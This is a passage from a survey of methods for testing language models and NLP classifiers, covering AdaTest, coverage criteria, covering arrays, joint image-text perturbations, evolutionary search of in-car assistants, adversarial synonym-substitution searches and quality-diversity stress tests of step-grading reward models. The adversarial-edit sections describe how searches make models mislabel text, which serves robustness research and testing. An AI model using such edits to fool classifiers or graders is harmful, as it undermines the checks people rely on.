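With both methods, people have to think of every sentence pattern themselves. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, hand much of that work to a language model. Their tool, AdaTest, runs in a loop:

1. The tester chooses a topic, such as negated praise, and supplies a few tests. The model under test may pass all of them.
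2. A second language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) reads about seven tests from the topic and writes dozens of similar ones.
3. A program runs the new tests on the model under test and sorts them by how badly it did.
4. The tester reads the top few, throws out the invalid ones, files the rest under the topic and returns to step 2.

Each new round of suggestions is based on the worst results, so the suggestions drift towards failures. One tester started from "This is not good", and a sentiment classifier's confidence that this was positive was 0. The confidence rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and, after two more rounds, to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

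Ribeiro and Lundberg report that people find five to ten times more bugs with AdaTest. The lower figure comes from one experiment and the higher from another. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning had eight minutes per task to find failures in a commercial sentiment classifier or a text-completion model, using either AdaTest or CheckList. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, participants had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

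In the other experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political opinions that a commercial filter would label toxic. They spent five minutes typing sentences and checking how the filter labeled them, then ten minutes using AdaTest, and found failures about ten times as fast with the tool. They used AdaTest second on each topic, so practice probably helped. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold gain.

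Failures per minute measures how quickly a search finds failures, not how many distinct problems it finds. A hundred sentences that fail for the same reason can count as a hundred failures if their wording differs enough. The search also selects for failures, so its failure rates don't show how accurate the model is in everyday use.

### Skills written as rules

AdaTest still needs a person to judge every test it keeps. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, try to remove that step by defining each skill so precisely that a program can produce both the test and its label. A definition starts with a filter over a collection *U* of sentences that people have already labelled. For instance,

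{ *s* | *s* ∈ *U* ∧ *s*.length < 10 ∧ *s*.label = neutral }

selects every neutral sentence with fewer than ten words. For some skills that is enough. For others, a second rule joins or replaces pieces of text and fixes the new label. To test negation at the end of a sentence, the program takes a negative sentence, puts "I thought that" in front and "but it wasn't" behind, and expects the model to call the result positive or neutral. It then lengthens the sentences by adding neutral words in places where English grammar allows them.

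The shop could similarly filter for messages about opened items that customers bought at most 14 days ago, for which the correct answer is always yes. A rule could then add "Sorry, I meant 20 days ago" to each message, which changes the correct answer to no.

Lee and colleagues compared their tests with CheckList's and with a hand-written suite for hate-speech detectors. Their tests used more than twenty times as many grammatical patterns and produced more failures for 22 of 25 skills, largely because there were more of them. For example, their program made 533,575 tests to check that a writer's own opinion outweighs other people's, compared with CheckList's 8,528, and BERT failed a smaller share of them (28% against 44%).

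The labels are a more serious problem. When people labelled a sample of the tests, they agreed with the program on 81% to 86% of them, so 14% to 19% of the labels are doubtful. The rules are easy to apply to sentences they don't suit. Lee and colleagues give the example "I agreed that the movie was bad but it didn't", which has no clearly correct label.

GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model from the previous section, failed 3% of CheckList's tests of negation at the end of a sentence and 61% of the generated ones. More varied wording may explain part of the gap, but bad labels probably explain much of it.

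The 3% also shows how quickly CheckList's original figures became outdated, since the commercial services of 2019 had failed 90% to 100% of such tests. Oddly, GPT-3.5 failed 54% of CheckList's tests of the form "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes", while the much weaker BERT failed about 3%. GPT-3.5 very likely understood "yes", so the cause is more likely to be how the experiment posed the question or scored the answer. A tester who sees a strong model fail a very simple test should read some of the answers before reporting that the model lacks a skill.

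### Taking the list from written requirements

In all these methods, someone has to invent the list. In other cases, the list already exists because a customer has written down what a program should do. The coverage criterion in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (July 2026) measures how many of those requirements a test suite exercises. It applies to code that a language model has written from a description, so the tests check the code rather than a model's answers to questions.

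A program first splits the description into sentences and treats each one as a requirement. It then asks a language model whether a given test follows from the whole description, and calculates the model's surprise, *H*, which is higher the less probability the model gives to a "yes". Next it asks again while boosting the model's attention to one requirement, meaning the weight that the model gives to that part of the text. The test *T* covers requirement *Rᵢ* if the boost lowers the surprise by enough:

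*H*(*T* | … *Rᵢ*⁺ …) − *H*(*T* | *R*) < τ

Here *R* is the full set of requirements, the plus sign marks the boosted requirement, and τ is a threshold of zero or less. The researchers tuned τ on a few examples to filter out noise. The coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

One of their examples is a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result and converts it to binary, but returns −1 if *n* is larger than *m*. A test checks that the inputs 7 and 5 give −1. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 at first and 0.75 once the program boosts the sentence about −1. The surprise (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) falls from 0.51 to 0.29, a change of −0.22. This is below a τ of −0.05, so the test covers that requirement. If boosting the sentence about rounding lowered the probability to 0.55, the surprise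 would rise to 0.60, and the test would not cover rounding.

Code coverage has the same gap here as it did with the booking program. If the code leaves out the −1 case, two ordinary tests still run every line, so the test with 7 and 5 looks redundant.

The researchers tried the criterion on two collections of Python tasks, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, using two mid-sized open models to measure the surprise. The criterion needs access to a model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models. Suites with higher prompt coverage caught more faults, even at equal size. With three tests per suite on HumanEval+, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of catching a fault by 39 percentage points with Qwen2.5-Coder and by 15 with Gemma 3. On LiveCodeBench the gains were 7 and 9 points, respectively.

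They also used the criterion to guide test writing. They gave GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, either the faulty code with its unreached lines marked or the description with its uncovered requirements marked, and had it write more tests. A fault counts as triggered if the faulty code behaves differently from a correct version on some test, and as detected if a test also fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct version.

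| Guidance | HumanEval+: triggered | HumanEval+: detected | LiveCodeBench: triggered | LiveCodeBench: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached lines of code | 61.4% | 18.2% | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Uncovered requirements | 92.0% | 48.9% | 76.5% | 57.4% |

Detection rises by about 31 and 34 points, but the columns for triggered faults suggest that better coverage is only part of the reason. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code triggered 54 of the 88 faults but detected only 16. For most of the triggered faults that went undetected, the test's expected answer was wrong, perhaps because GPT-4.1-nano based it on the faulty code's behaviour. Showing the model the description might have helped a lot, even without marking uncovered requirements. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of the coverage criterion from the effect of seeing the description.

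The shop could check which sentences of its written policy the test suite covers. For a policy of a page or two, a person could do this by hand in an afternoon, which seems safer than relying on a method that nobody has tried on customer messages.

### What the author of the list did not think of

A list of skills contains only what its author thought of, so a test suite can cover the whole list and still miss the failures that matter most. Defenders of lists argue that they at least make omissions visible, since an empty cell in a grid is easy to spot.

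Ribeiro and colleagues have some evidence that a list of skills helps testers. They had 18 people spend two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without the list tested 3.2 skills on average, and those with it tested 7.5. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers counted skills using their own list. The number of bugs is better evidence. Testers with the list found 5.5 bugs that they considered worth investigating, against 2.2 without it, and an outside rater gave the bugs almost the same severity ratings as the testers did. Each group had only six people, but the difference is large.

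A cell that contains tests can still hide an omission, which is harder to notice than an empty cell. CheckList had tests for clear praise and for negated praise, so a grid would have shown both cells as done. Those tests found failure rates of only 4% and 0% in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, but people in the AdaTest experiment found many failures in the same classifier on the same two topics. For instance, it labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" neutral.

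A grid also doesn't show when a whole row, or skill, is missing. When Microsoft's own team tried CheckList, they added skills that were not on the original list, such as handling complaints that depend on an unstated expectation ("There was no AC"). A team at a large software company was building a detector for tasks mentioned in emails. They had used CheckList to test that swapping names made no difference, but had never swapped a name for "I". In an hour with AdaTest, they found that this swap made the detector fail, and they discovered sentence patterns they had not thought to test.

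AdaTest has blind spots too, because people still choose the topics and decide which tests are valid. In the experiment with political opinions, participants also wrote sentences on behalf of the side they disagreed with. Outside raters from that side accepted those sentences half as often as sentences by its supporters. A list by several people who know different customers should therefore be better than a longer list by one person.

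The objection is right that covering a whole list does not show that a model is ready for use. A list is still worth writing because testers without one seem to overlook even more. Programs that search for missing concepts may help, and the shop's testers can also draw 100 of last month's messages at random and try to assign each to a row of the grid. Any message that fits nowhere points to a missing skill. If all 100 fit, the testers can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of last month's messages fall outside the list, which could still be about 300 messages if the shop received 10,000.

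## Is it enough to test every pair of conditions together?

CheckList's grid has one row per skill, so an assistant can pass every row and still fail when one message combines two difficulties. It might handle misspellings and long messages separately, but not a long message full of misspellings. The number of possible combinations quickly grows too large to test, so software testers often settle for including every pair of conditions together in at least one test.

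### Pairs, triples and covering arrays

The refund shop's testers already have four yes/no conditions: misspelled, long, non-native writer and two questions. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, they can describe any message with four digits. For example, 1010 is a short, misspelled message from a non-native writer with one question. There are 16 such combinations. There are also six ways to choose two conditions, and any two can take four pairs of values (00, 01, 10 and 11), which makes 24 pairs. Five tests cover all 24:

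| Test | Misspelled | Long | Non-native | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In any two columns, Test A supplies 00, the test whose only 0 is in the left column supplies 01, the test whose only 0 is in the right column supplies 10, and the remaining two tests supply 11. No suite of four tests can supply all four combinations for every pair of columns.

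The general measure is *t*-way coverage, which Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define as

coverage = |*Dᵗ*| ÷ |*Uᵗ*|

Here *Uᵗ* is the set of all valid combinations of values, over every choice of *t* conditions, and *Dᵗ* is the set of those that appear in the test suite. A combination is valid if it can occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs on three operating systems with three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. That makes 36 set-ups, but a compatibility rule excludes two of them. Nine tests cover every valid pair of values in the remaining 34.

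A suite that covers every *t*-way combination is called a covering array. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* writes it as CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*), for *N* tests of *k* conditions with *v* values each, so the shop's suite is a CA(5; 2, 4, 2). Finding the smallest array is computationally hard, so practical tools produce one that is nearly as small.

The shop's five tests have 100% two-way coverage but cover only 20 of the 32 three-way combinations, or 62.5%. They miss, for example, a misspelled, short message with a single question, such as "refnud lamp?". The assistant may fail on it because there are so few other words to show what the customer wants. Tests C, D and E all contain misspellings, but each is also long or has two questions. None of the five tests has exactly one difficulty. Covering all the three-way combinations takes eight tests, for instance the eight with an even number of 1s.

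### Why pairs became the custom

The case for testing small combinations of conditions comes from records of software failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two conditions caused most failures, combinations of three or more caused progressively fewer, and no failure needed more than six. For the web server in one of these studies, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that a single value, such as a file name that was too long, caused about 40% of failures. Another 30% needed two values, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Testing every pair could have missed roughly 30% of that server's failures. NIST recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance.

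If no failure depends on more than *t* conditions, a test suite that covers every *t*-way combination is in a sense as good as an exhaustive one. This assumes that one test is enough to show how a program handles a combination. That is not true of a language model, which can pass one test of a combination and fail another, as the assistant did with the two-question messages.

A covering array reduces the number of combinations to test, but the shop pays for each answer it grades and needs many messages per combination anyway. Suppose it can grade about 250 answers. If it sends 50 messages for each of the array's five tests, every pair of conditions gets at least 50 messages, but twelve of the triples get none. If it instead sends 16 messages for each of the sixteen possible combinations, 256 in total, every pair gets 64 messages and every triple gets 32. With so few conditions, the shop has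 little reason to use only a covering array.

### Combinations that were missing from training

Testers can also compare the combinations in two sets of data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed this for machine learning, where the list of all possible combinations may include many that never occur in practice. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another:

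set difference = |*Dᵗ* (deployment) not in *Dᵗ* (training)| ÷ |*Dᵗ* (deployment)|

Suppose the shop's tuning data contains every pair of conditions except two: it has no long messages from non-native writers and no messages from non-native writers with two questions. If the messages from abroad contain all 24 pairs, the two-way set difference is 2 ÷ 24, or about 8%. A value of 0% means that every pair in the messages from abroad also occurs in the tuning data, and 100% means that none does. The measure ignores frequency, so it is 8% whether ten or ten thousand messages from abroad contain the missing pairs.

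Cody and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a model on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it shows, whether that digit has a closed loop, how much ink the image contains, and which of 25 regions a second neural network's summary of the image falls into. They then compared pairs of these values in both directions.

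| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated-image pairs absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% or less (9%) | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The last column, which the formula above describes, hardly follows the fall in accuracy. The reverse comparison follows it much better. However, the set difference did identify difficult individual images. At 45°, accuracy was 18% on images with at least one pair absent from training, and 49% on the rest.

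The result depends heavily on the choice of factors. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the 25 regions. Two of the other factors are determined by the correct answer, so a tester would have to label the new images before using those factors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) compared correctly and incorrectly classified items in six small datasets. Coverage nearly always differed between the two groups, but the size of the difference varied a lot between datasets. Part of the difference may come from group size, since an accurate classifier makes few mistakes and a small group contains fewer combinations.

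### What single-change tests miss

Measuring how much a small test suite misses requires running the large one as well. Wan and Wang did this in *M3-Test* (November 2026) for vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They took 1,500 questions from three public collections and altered the pictures in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the questions in five ways (typing errors, letters replaced by neighbouring keys, confusions typical of scanned text, spacing and punctuation, and capitalisation). They applied each alteration at four strengths.

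This gives 20 altered pictures and 20 altered wordings per question, or 40 single changes. Pairing every altered picture with every altered wording gives 400 joint changes. Including the original and the single changes, each of the four models answered 441 versions of each question, about 2.6 million answers in all. The text edits never touched digits, negations or very short words. Two people checked 300 edited questions and found the meaning intact in all of them.

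In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was slightly blurred, and again when only the question contained a few scanning errors. With both changes, it answered "Brown".

The main results concern questions that a model answered correctly in the original and under all 40 single changes:

| Model | Questions passing all single changes | Joint answers that were wrong | Questions with at least one wrong joint answer |
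|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.0% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.4% | 26% |

The last two columns can differ so much because each question gets 400 chances to fail. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions under 400 joint changes each, and 1,111 of its 216,000 answers were wrong. Those mistakes fell on 155 questions (29%), an average of about seven each. The same number of mistakes could have fit within three questions, while scattering them at random would have affected about 87% of the 540.

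An average over answers estimates how often a random joint change causes a mistake, while the share of affected questions shows how many the model gets wrong under at least one joint change in the library. This share also depends on the size of the library. It fell to about 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15% for Qwen3-VL when the library had only three kinds of change to the picture and three to the text.

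Random variation explains only a little of this. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, and more than 94% of each model's affected questions still had at least one failure. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a grading error would matter most, and confirmed 57. All four models are small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so their failure rates are weak evidence about frontier models.

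### Choosing 25 tests out of 400

Because Wan and Wang had all 400 results for each question, they could work out what any smaller suite would have found. They used two measures, both limited to questions that pass in their original form and with each change made alone. A question is "affected" if it fails under at least one of the 400 joint changes.

discovery = affected questions that fail a test in the suite ÷ all affected questions

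residual failure = affected questions that pass the whole suite ÷ all questions that pass the whole suite

One small suite uses only the strongest version of each change, which takes 25 tests. For Qwen2.5-VL, 92 of the 155 affected questions failed at least one of these tests, so discovery was 59%. Of the 448 questions that passed all 25, 63 failed another test in the library, so residual failure was 14%. Using all 100 tests in which both changes had the same strength raised discovery to 78% and lowered residual failure to 8%.

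A pairwise covering array also takes 25 tests if the tester treats the kind of picture change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength as four separate factors. Every kind of picture change is then tested with every kind of text change, but at only one of the sixteen combinations of strengths. If the tester instead treats each kind and strength together as a single value, such as "blur at strength 1", there are just two factors with 20 values each, and covering every pair takes all 400 tests.

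The next table gives discovery after 25 tests. Edits that left the input unchanged are replaced by the next test in the order, which is why the strongest-first figure is higher than the 59% above.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

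Covering arrays found more of the affected questions than random choice did, but even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer than strongest-first. Wan and Wang's learned order ranked the 400 joint changes by how often they had made the other three models fail on pictures that were not in the test. Its advantage over strongest-first was largest when few tests were run. After ten tests, the learned order had found about 70% of the affected questions and strongest-first about 30%, but after 200 the two were close.

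The learned order takes few answers only if a team already has the other models' results. Screening a new model on 300 questions and running 25 joint tests on those that pass takes 10,000 to 13,000 answers. Collecting the other models' results from scratch takes another 327,000 to 420,000.

Strong changes may work well because many joint failures are just two small effects added together. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, studied this using the model's margin, meaning how strongly it prefers the correct answer to the wrong one it eventually gives. If the two effects simply add up, then

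margin with both changes = margin with picture change + margin with text change − original margin

Suppose the original margin is 3 and either change alone reduces it to 1. The model still answers correctly after either change, but the formula predicts a margin of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 with both, which means a wrong answer. Duan and colleagues count a failure as a true interaction only if the predicted margin is positive and the model still fails. Of the confirmed joint failures for which they had scores, 16.5% met this test. The rest required no interaction between picture and text, so a tester who can see a model's scores could use the single-change results to guess which combinations are risky.

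But strength does not fully explain the missed failures. Qwen2.5-VL's 25 strongest tests missed some affected questions, and more than half of these failed when the picture change was at full strength and the text change was one step weaker. Wan and Wang generated the edits for each strength separately, so the weaker text change may put typing errors in different words. Some of the missed failures may therefore depend on which letters changed rather than how many.

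### When there are too many combinations to list

A full library like this one is possible only while the number of combinations stays small. Each new yes/no condition doubles that number, so ten conditions make 1,024 combinations and twenty make over a million. Twenty inputs with ten values each, an example from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), make 10²⁰ combinations. The number of pairs grows far more slowly, and eight tests can cover every pair of settings for twenty yes/no conditions. But those eight tests cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations that involve many conditions.

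Another approach is to use the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) did this for in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, including one at BMW. It described each request by 13 features, of which six concern content (such as the type of place, cuisine and minimum rating), four concern style (such as politeness and slang), and three concern the kinds of error that speech recognition or hesitant speech might introduce. These features allow 11,664,000 combinations, which would take about 22 months to test at five seconds each.

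STELLAR uses an evolutionary search, which works as follows:

1. A program picks 20 random combinations of features and removes contradictions, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, turns each combination into a request of up to twelve words, such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
3. The assistant answers, and the program gives it two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how well the recommended place matches the request. The other comes from a judging model and measures whether the reply is relevant, direct and helpful about the next step. A score below 0.75 on either counts as a failure.
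4. The program favours the combinations with the worst scores and makes new ones from them. It swaps features between two requests, for instance giving the Italian restaurant's cuisine to the German bar, and changes a few features at random.
5. It drops near-duplicates and repeats from step 2 until time runs out.

Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures of BMW's assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years of testing experience. The expert considered all nine realistic, but had not seen two of them in earlier tests. In one of those two, the assistant included a speech error in the search ("I could not find ae supermarket"). In the other, it gave the driver technical instructions about search filters.

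The search may also select answers that the judging model scored too low by mistake, because it looks for low scores whatever their cause. On 30 answers that people had also rated, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed failures, was 0.71 out of 1. The score for matching the request is more dependable, since a program calculates it from the details of the recommended place.

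*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026) added assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating, with 18 features and 1.87 billion combinations. The researchers also tried a version of the search that rewards requests that differ from failures it has already found. The table compares both versions of the search with random testing and with a suite based on four-way combinations. Each cell gives the average number of failures found in two hours across three language models, followed by the share of failure types reached. The researchers calculated the shares from equal numbers of failures to make them comparable.

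| Assistant | Search | Search for varied failures | Four-way | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, public data | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) | 48 (85%) | 50 (82%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) | 122 (94%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car control, open-source | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 57 (28%) | 25 (54%) |

The plain search found the most failures for all three assistants, but they were often of the same few types. The search that rewarded variety found more types, so a team that wants a list of different problems to fix would probably prefer that one.

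Four-way testing did no better than random testing on navigation, perhaps because random tests already cover most four-way combinations. A run had about 900 tests, and if four features have three values each, 900 random tests hit each combination of the four about eleven times on average. On car control, four-way testing found more than twice as many failures as random testing but only about half as many types of failure.

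On BMW's own car-control assistant, search found significantly more failures than the unguided methods with only one of the three language models. With GPT-5, four-way testing found 36 failures on average, random testing found 32, and the two searches for varied failures found 31 and 29. A search needs a pattern in the failures to guide it, and there may have been little pattern here. A search of 900 tests also covers less than 0.01% of the navigation combinations, so finding no failures is weak evidence that the rest are safe.

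## How are adversarial test sets built, and when are they fair to the models compared?

STELLAR uses an assistant's earlier answers to decide what to test next, but it still describes each request by features its builders chose in advance. Other testers collect inputs because a particular model gets them wrong. Such an adversarial set exposes that model's faults well, but it is much less useful for comparing the model with others, because that model's mistakes determined what went into the test.

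### Searching for small edits

Suppose the shop uses a model to sort messages into "refund request" and "other", and a tester wants to reword a correctly sorted message so that the model gets it wrong. Kumar and Mishra group such edits into changes to characters, words and whole sentences. Even if the tester changes only words, a twenty-word message with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. That is too many to try, so a program has to search for one that the model gets wrong.

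Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing*, describe a framework for such searches called AORTA. Write *P* for the instruction to the model, *x* for the text and *y* for the correct label. The objective is to find the edit δ that minimises

the model's confidence in *y*, given [*P*, *x*] + δ, with δ in *C*

Here *C* is the set of edits that the constraints allow. A constraint might limit the share of words that change, or require each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. The search succeeds once the model gives a wrong label. In one example, replacing "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions" made ChatGPT label a negative text as positive.

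Xiao and colleagues' own search method works as follows:

1. A program blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the model's confidence falls.
2. Starting with the most important word, it tries synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It skips very common words.
3. It keeps the few versions with the lowest confidence and moves on to the next word. With the usual limits of one and six, the number it keeps is 1 + 5 × the share of versions that lowered the confidence. If three out of five did, it keeps four.
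4. If the best version so far is better than the worst one it has just kept, it brings that version back. It stops when the label is wrong or no words remain.

The researchers tested this on five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using three datasets of financial news, general news and film reviews. On average, the search found a successful edit for 86% of the texts that a model had first labelled correctly. For the largest model on general news, the search succeeded for 71% of texts, compared with 13% for edits in the style of CheckList and 10% for those from Naik and colleagues' stress test. *BASFuzz* (2025), a later search tool that also covers text generation, reports 90% effectiveness across six datasets.

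The 86%, like the share of affected questions in M3-Test, includes every text for which any of the many rewordings tried caused a mistake. Some of those rewordings may also have changed the correct label. Xiao and colleagues judged quality by the share of words changed, fluency and the number of grammatical errors, which they consider more verifiable than human assessment. However, a rewording can be fluent and still change the meaning of the text.

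AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues, shows why people need to check edited test items. The team applied 14 published edit methods to GLUE tasks and had people label the results. They filtered out about 90% of the edited items because these had either changed meaning or misled the labelers too.

### An audit of robustness tests from 2023

Two years later, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) asked in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* whether larger models had solved NLP's old robustness problems. They fine-tuned 19 models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters on particular tasks and prompted several others with only instructions and examples. They used four kinds of test: out-of-distribution (OOD) and challenge sets, CheckList, contrast sets, and adversarial edits.

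To find adversarial edits, Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 100 items from each of two tasks, news classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference). Researchers usually count an edit as successful if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues also required that the correct label stay the same and that the edited text get past a filter trained to detect such edits. For one model on the inference task, these conditions cut the success rate of a method called TextFooler from 94.9% to 6%. This is an extreme case, because they had trained the filter on TextFooler's own edits. With a method that the filter had not been trained on, the rate still fell by 51.5 percentage points on inference and 20.3 on news.

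For a test of the model itself, only the condition about labels matters. A filter may stop a message from reaching the shop's assistant, but it doesn't correct the answer the assistant would give. On inference, three of the five methods changed the correct label in about 40% of items on average, and another did so even more often. On news, the figure was between 11% and 32%. GPT-4 made these judgements with an estimated error of 10% to 20%, so the percentages are rough, but they are high enough to make an unchecked success rate unreliable. If Xiao and colleagues' synonyms changed labels about as often, a substantial part of their 86% was not failure.

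Some of the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, by contrast, were too easy. Gupta and colleagues collected pairings of training and test data from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and kept 101 pairings. In 14 of these, at least one model scored above 90% on the reference data and lost no more than three points on the other set. They concluded that further work on those 14 would reveal little about robustness. For instance, models trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset, did well on a second MNLI test set and on SNLI, but did poorly on DNLI. GLUE-X includes the two easy sets but not DNLI.

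Nearly all the pairings for checking claims and recognising paraphrases remained difficult. The challenge sets for sentiment had become easy, but many for inference and reading comprehension had not. The best scores on the parts of Naik and colleagues' stress test ranged from 77% to 91%, much higher than in 2018.

CheckList revealed larger gaps. All 19 models scored above 89% on a standard test of recognising duplicate questions, but one scored only 51% on CheckList's tests for the same task. On seven of the 53 tests, no model exceeded 60%. Larger models were generally better, but on several tests a model scored ten points lower than the next smaller one.

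On contrast sets, the 11-billion-parameter model Flan-T5 scored much lower on whole groups than on the original items, partly because groups are scored more strictly. Comparing its results with those Gardner and colleagues reported in 2020 is more informative. Group scores had risen a lot on film reviews and Quoref, but on BoolQ and DROP they had not kept up with gains in ordinary scores. Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise the group score on any dataset.

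Gupta and colleagues' criticism of the tests has held up better than their findings about models. BOSS, published the same year, also rejected many OOD pairings as too easy, and a year later Xiao and colleagues' success rates still depended on automatic checks of the edits. But Gupta and colleagues didn't test the largest models, and they saw little evidence that larger models would close the CheckList gap. The 2026 results on consistency and on CORE-Bench OOD suggest that much stronger models are also steadier, but those results come from different tests, so they don't show that the gaps on CheckList and contrast sets have closed.

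### People writing items against a live model

A person who writes new items can make sure that the correct answer is clear. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a writer submits an item, immediately sees whether a model answers it correctly, and has an incentive to find items the model gets wrong.

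At the shop, a writer might try "I bought a kettle and a lamp 20 days ago and have only opened the kettle. Can I return the lamp?" The policy allows this because the lamp is unopened. If the assistant answers no and a second person agrees that the answer should be yes, the message enters the test set. The shop can then train the assistant on such messages and ask the writers to start again, though they will probably have to find a different weakness.

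Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020, contains three rounds of inference items collected in this way. The model in the loop was BERT at first and later RoBERTa, a stronger one. Gupta and colleagues give the best score in each round among models that got at least 85% on their ordinary test:

| ANLI round | Best accuracy | Points below the same model's ordinary score |
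|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 26.1 |
| 2 | 53.5% | 38.6 |
| 3 | 49.6% | 42.5 |

Guessing would get 33%. The later rounds were harder, as their builders intended, even for models that had not been in the loop.

Dynabench, a platform that Facebook AI launched in September 2020, collects adversarial test items in continuous rounds. When models master one round, the organisers can start another in which people write items to fool a better model. This keeps the test difficult, but scores from different rounds are not comparable. A model that gets 60% in one round and 55% in the next may have improved if the second set of items was harder.

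### A grid that keeps the hardest item in each cell

Writers and search programs can both return repeatedly to the same weakness. Quality-diversity search prevents this by dividing the possible inputs into a grid and keeping only the best item found in each cell. For a tester, the best item is the hardest valid one. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, comes from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses it to produce training questions, sets out the rule:

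1. Pick an item from the grid and alter it.
2. Work out which cell the new item belongs to, and score it.
3. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or the new item has a higher score than the current one. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat.

The shop's testers could use the deadline for one side of the grid and misspellings for the other. They might ask the assistant each message ten times and score the message by the share of wrong answers, after confirming that the policy gives a clear answer. A search might produce this grid:

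| | No misspellings | One or two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| On the deadline | 0.4 | 0.6 | empty |
| After the deadline | 0.1 | 0.2 | empty |

Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, here 7 of 9, or 78%. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the scores in the filled cells, here 1.7. As *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) explains, it rises with any improvement in quality or diversity. If the search replaces the message in the middle cell with one that scores 0.9, coverage stays at 78% and the sum rises to 2.0. Very different results can have the same sum, since one cell at 0.9 adds as much as three at 0.3.

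A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a failure, either. The assistant always answered the message in the top left cell correctly. If the testers count a message as a failure when at least half the answers are wrong, only one cell in nine contains one. Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) found a similar gap between filled and successful cells in *Diverse Prompts*, where they used MAP-Elites to search for good instructions rather than hard questions. On a set of logic puzzles, the search filled 84% to 100% of a 25-cell grid, depending on the model, but only 20% of the cells contained an instruction with which the model solved more than 55% of the puzzles.

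In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) applied the method to models that grade each step of a mathematical solution. They edited correct solutions to school-level problems so that the final answer became wrong, then checked whether the grade went up. Their grid crossed five kinds of edit with five sizes. A program compared the final answer with the known one before and after each edit, so the test avoided the label problem that affects synonym searches.

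With the average of the step grades as the overall grade, one grader gave 44 of the edited solutions a higher grade than the originals. The largest rise was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the lowest step grade as the overall grade, this happened only once. The difference follows from how an average works. If a solution has *k* steps with an average grade of *r*, adding *m* steps with an average grade of *u* changes the overall average by

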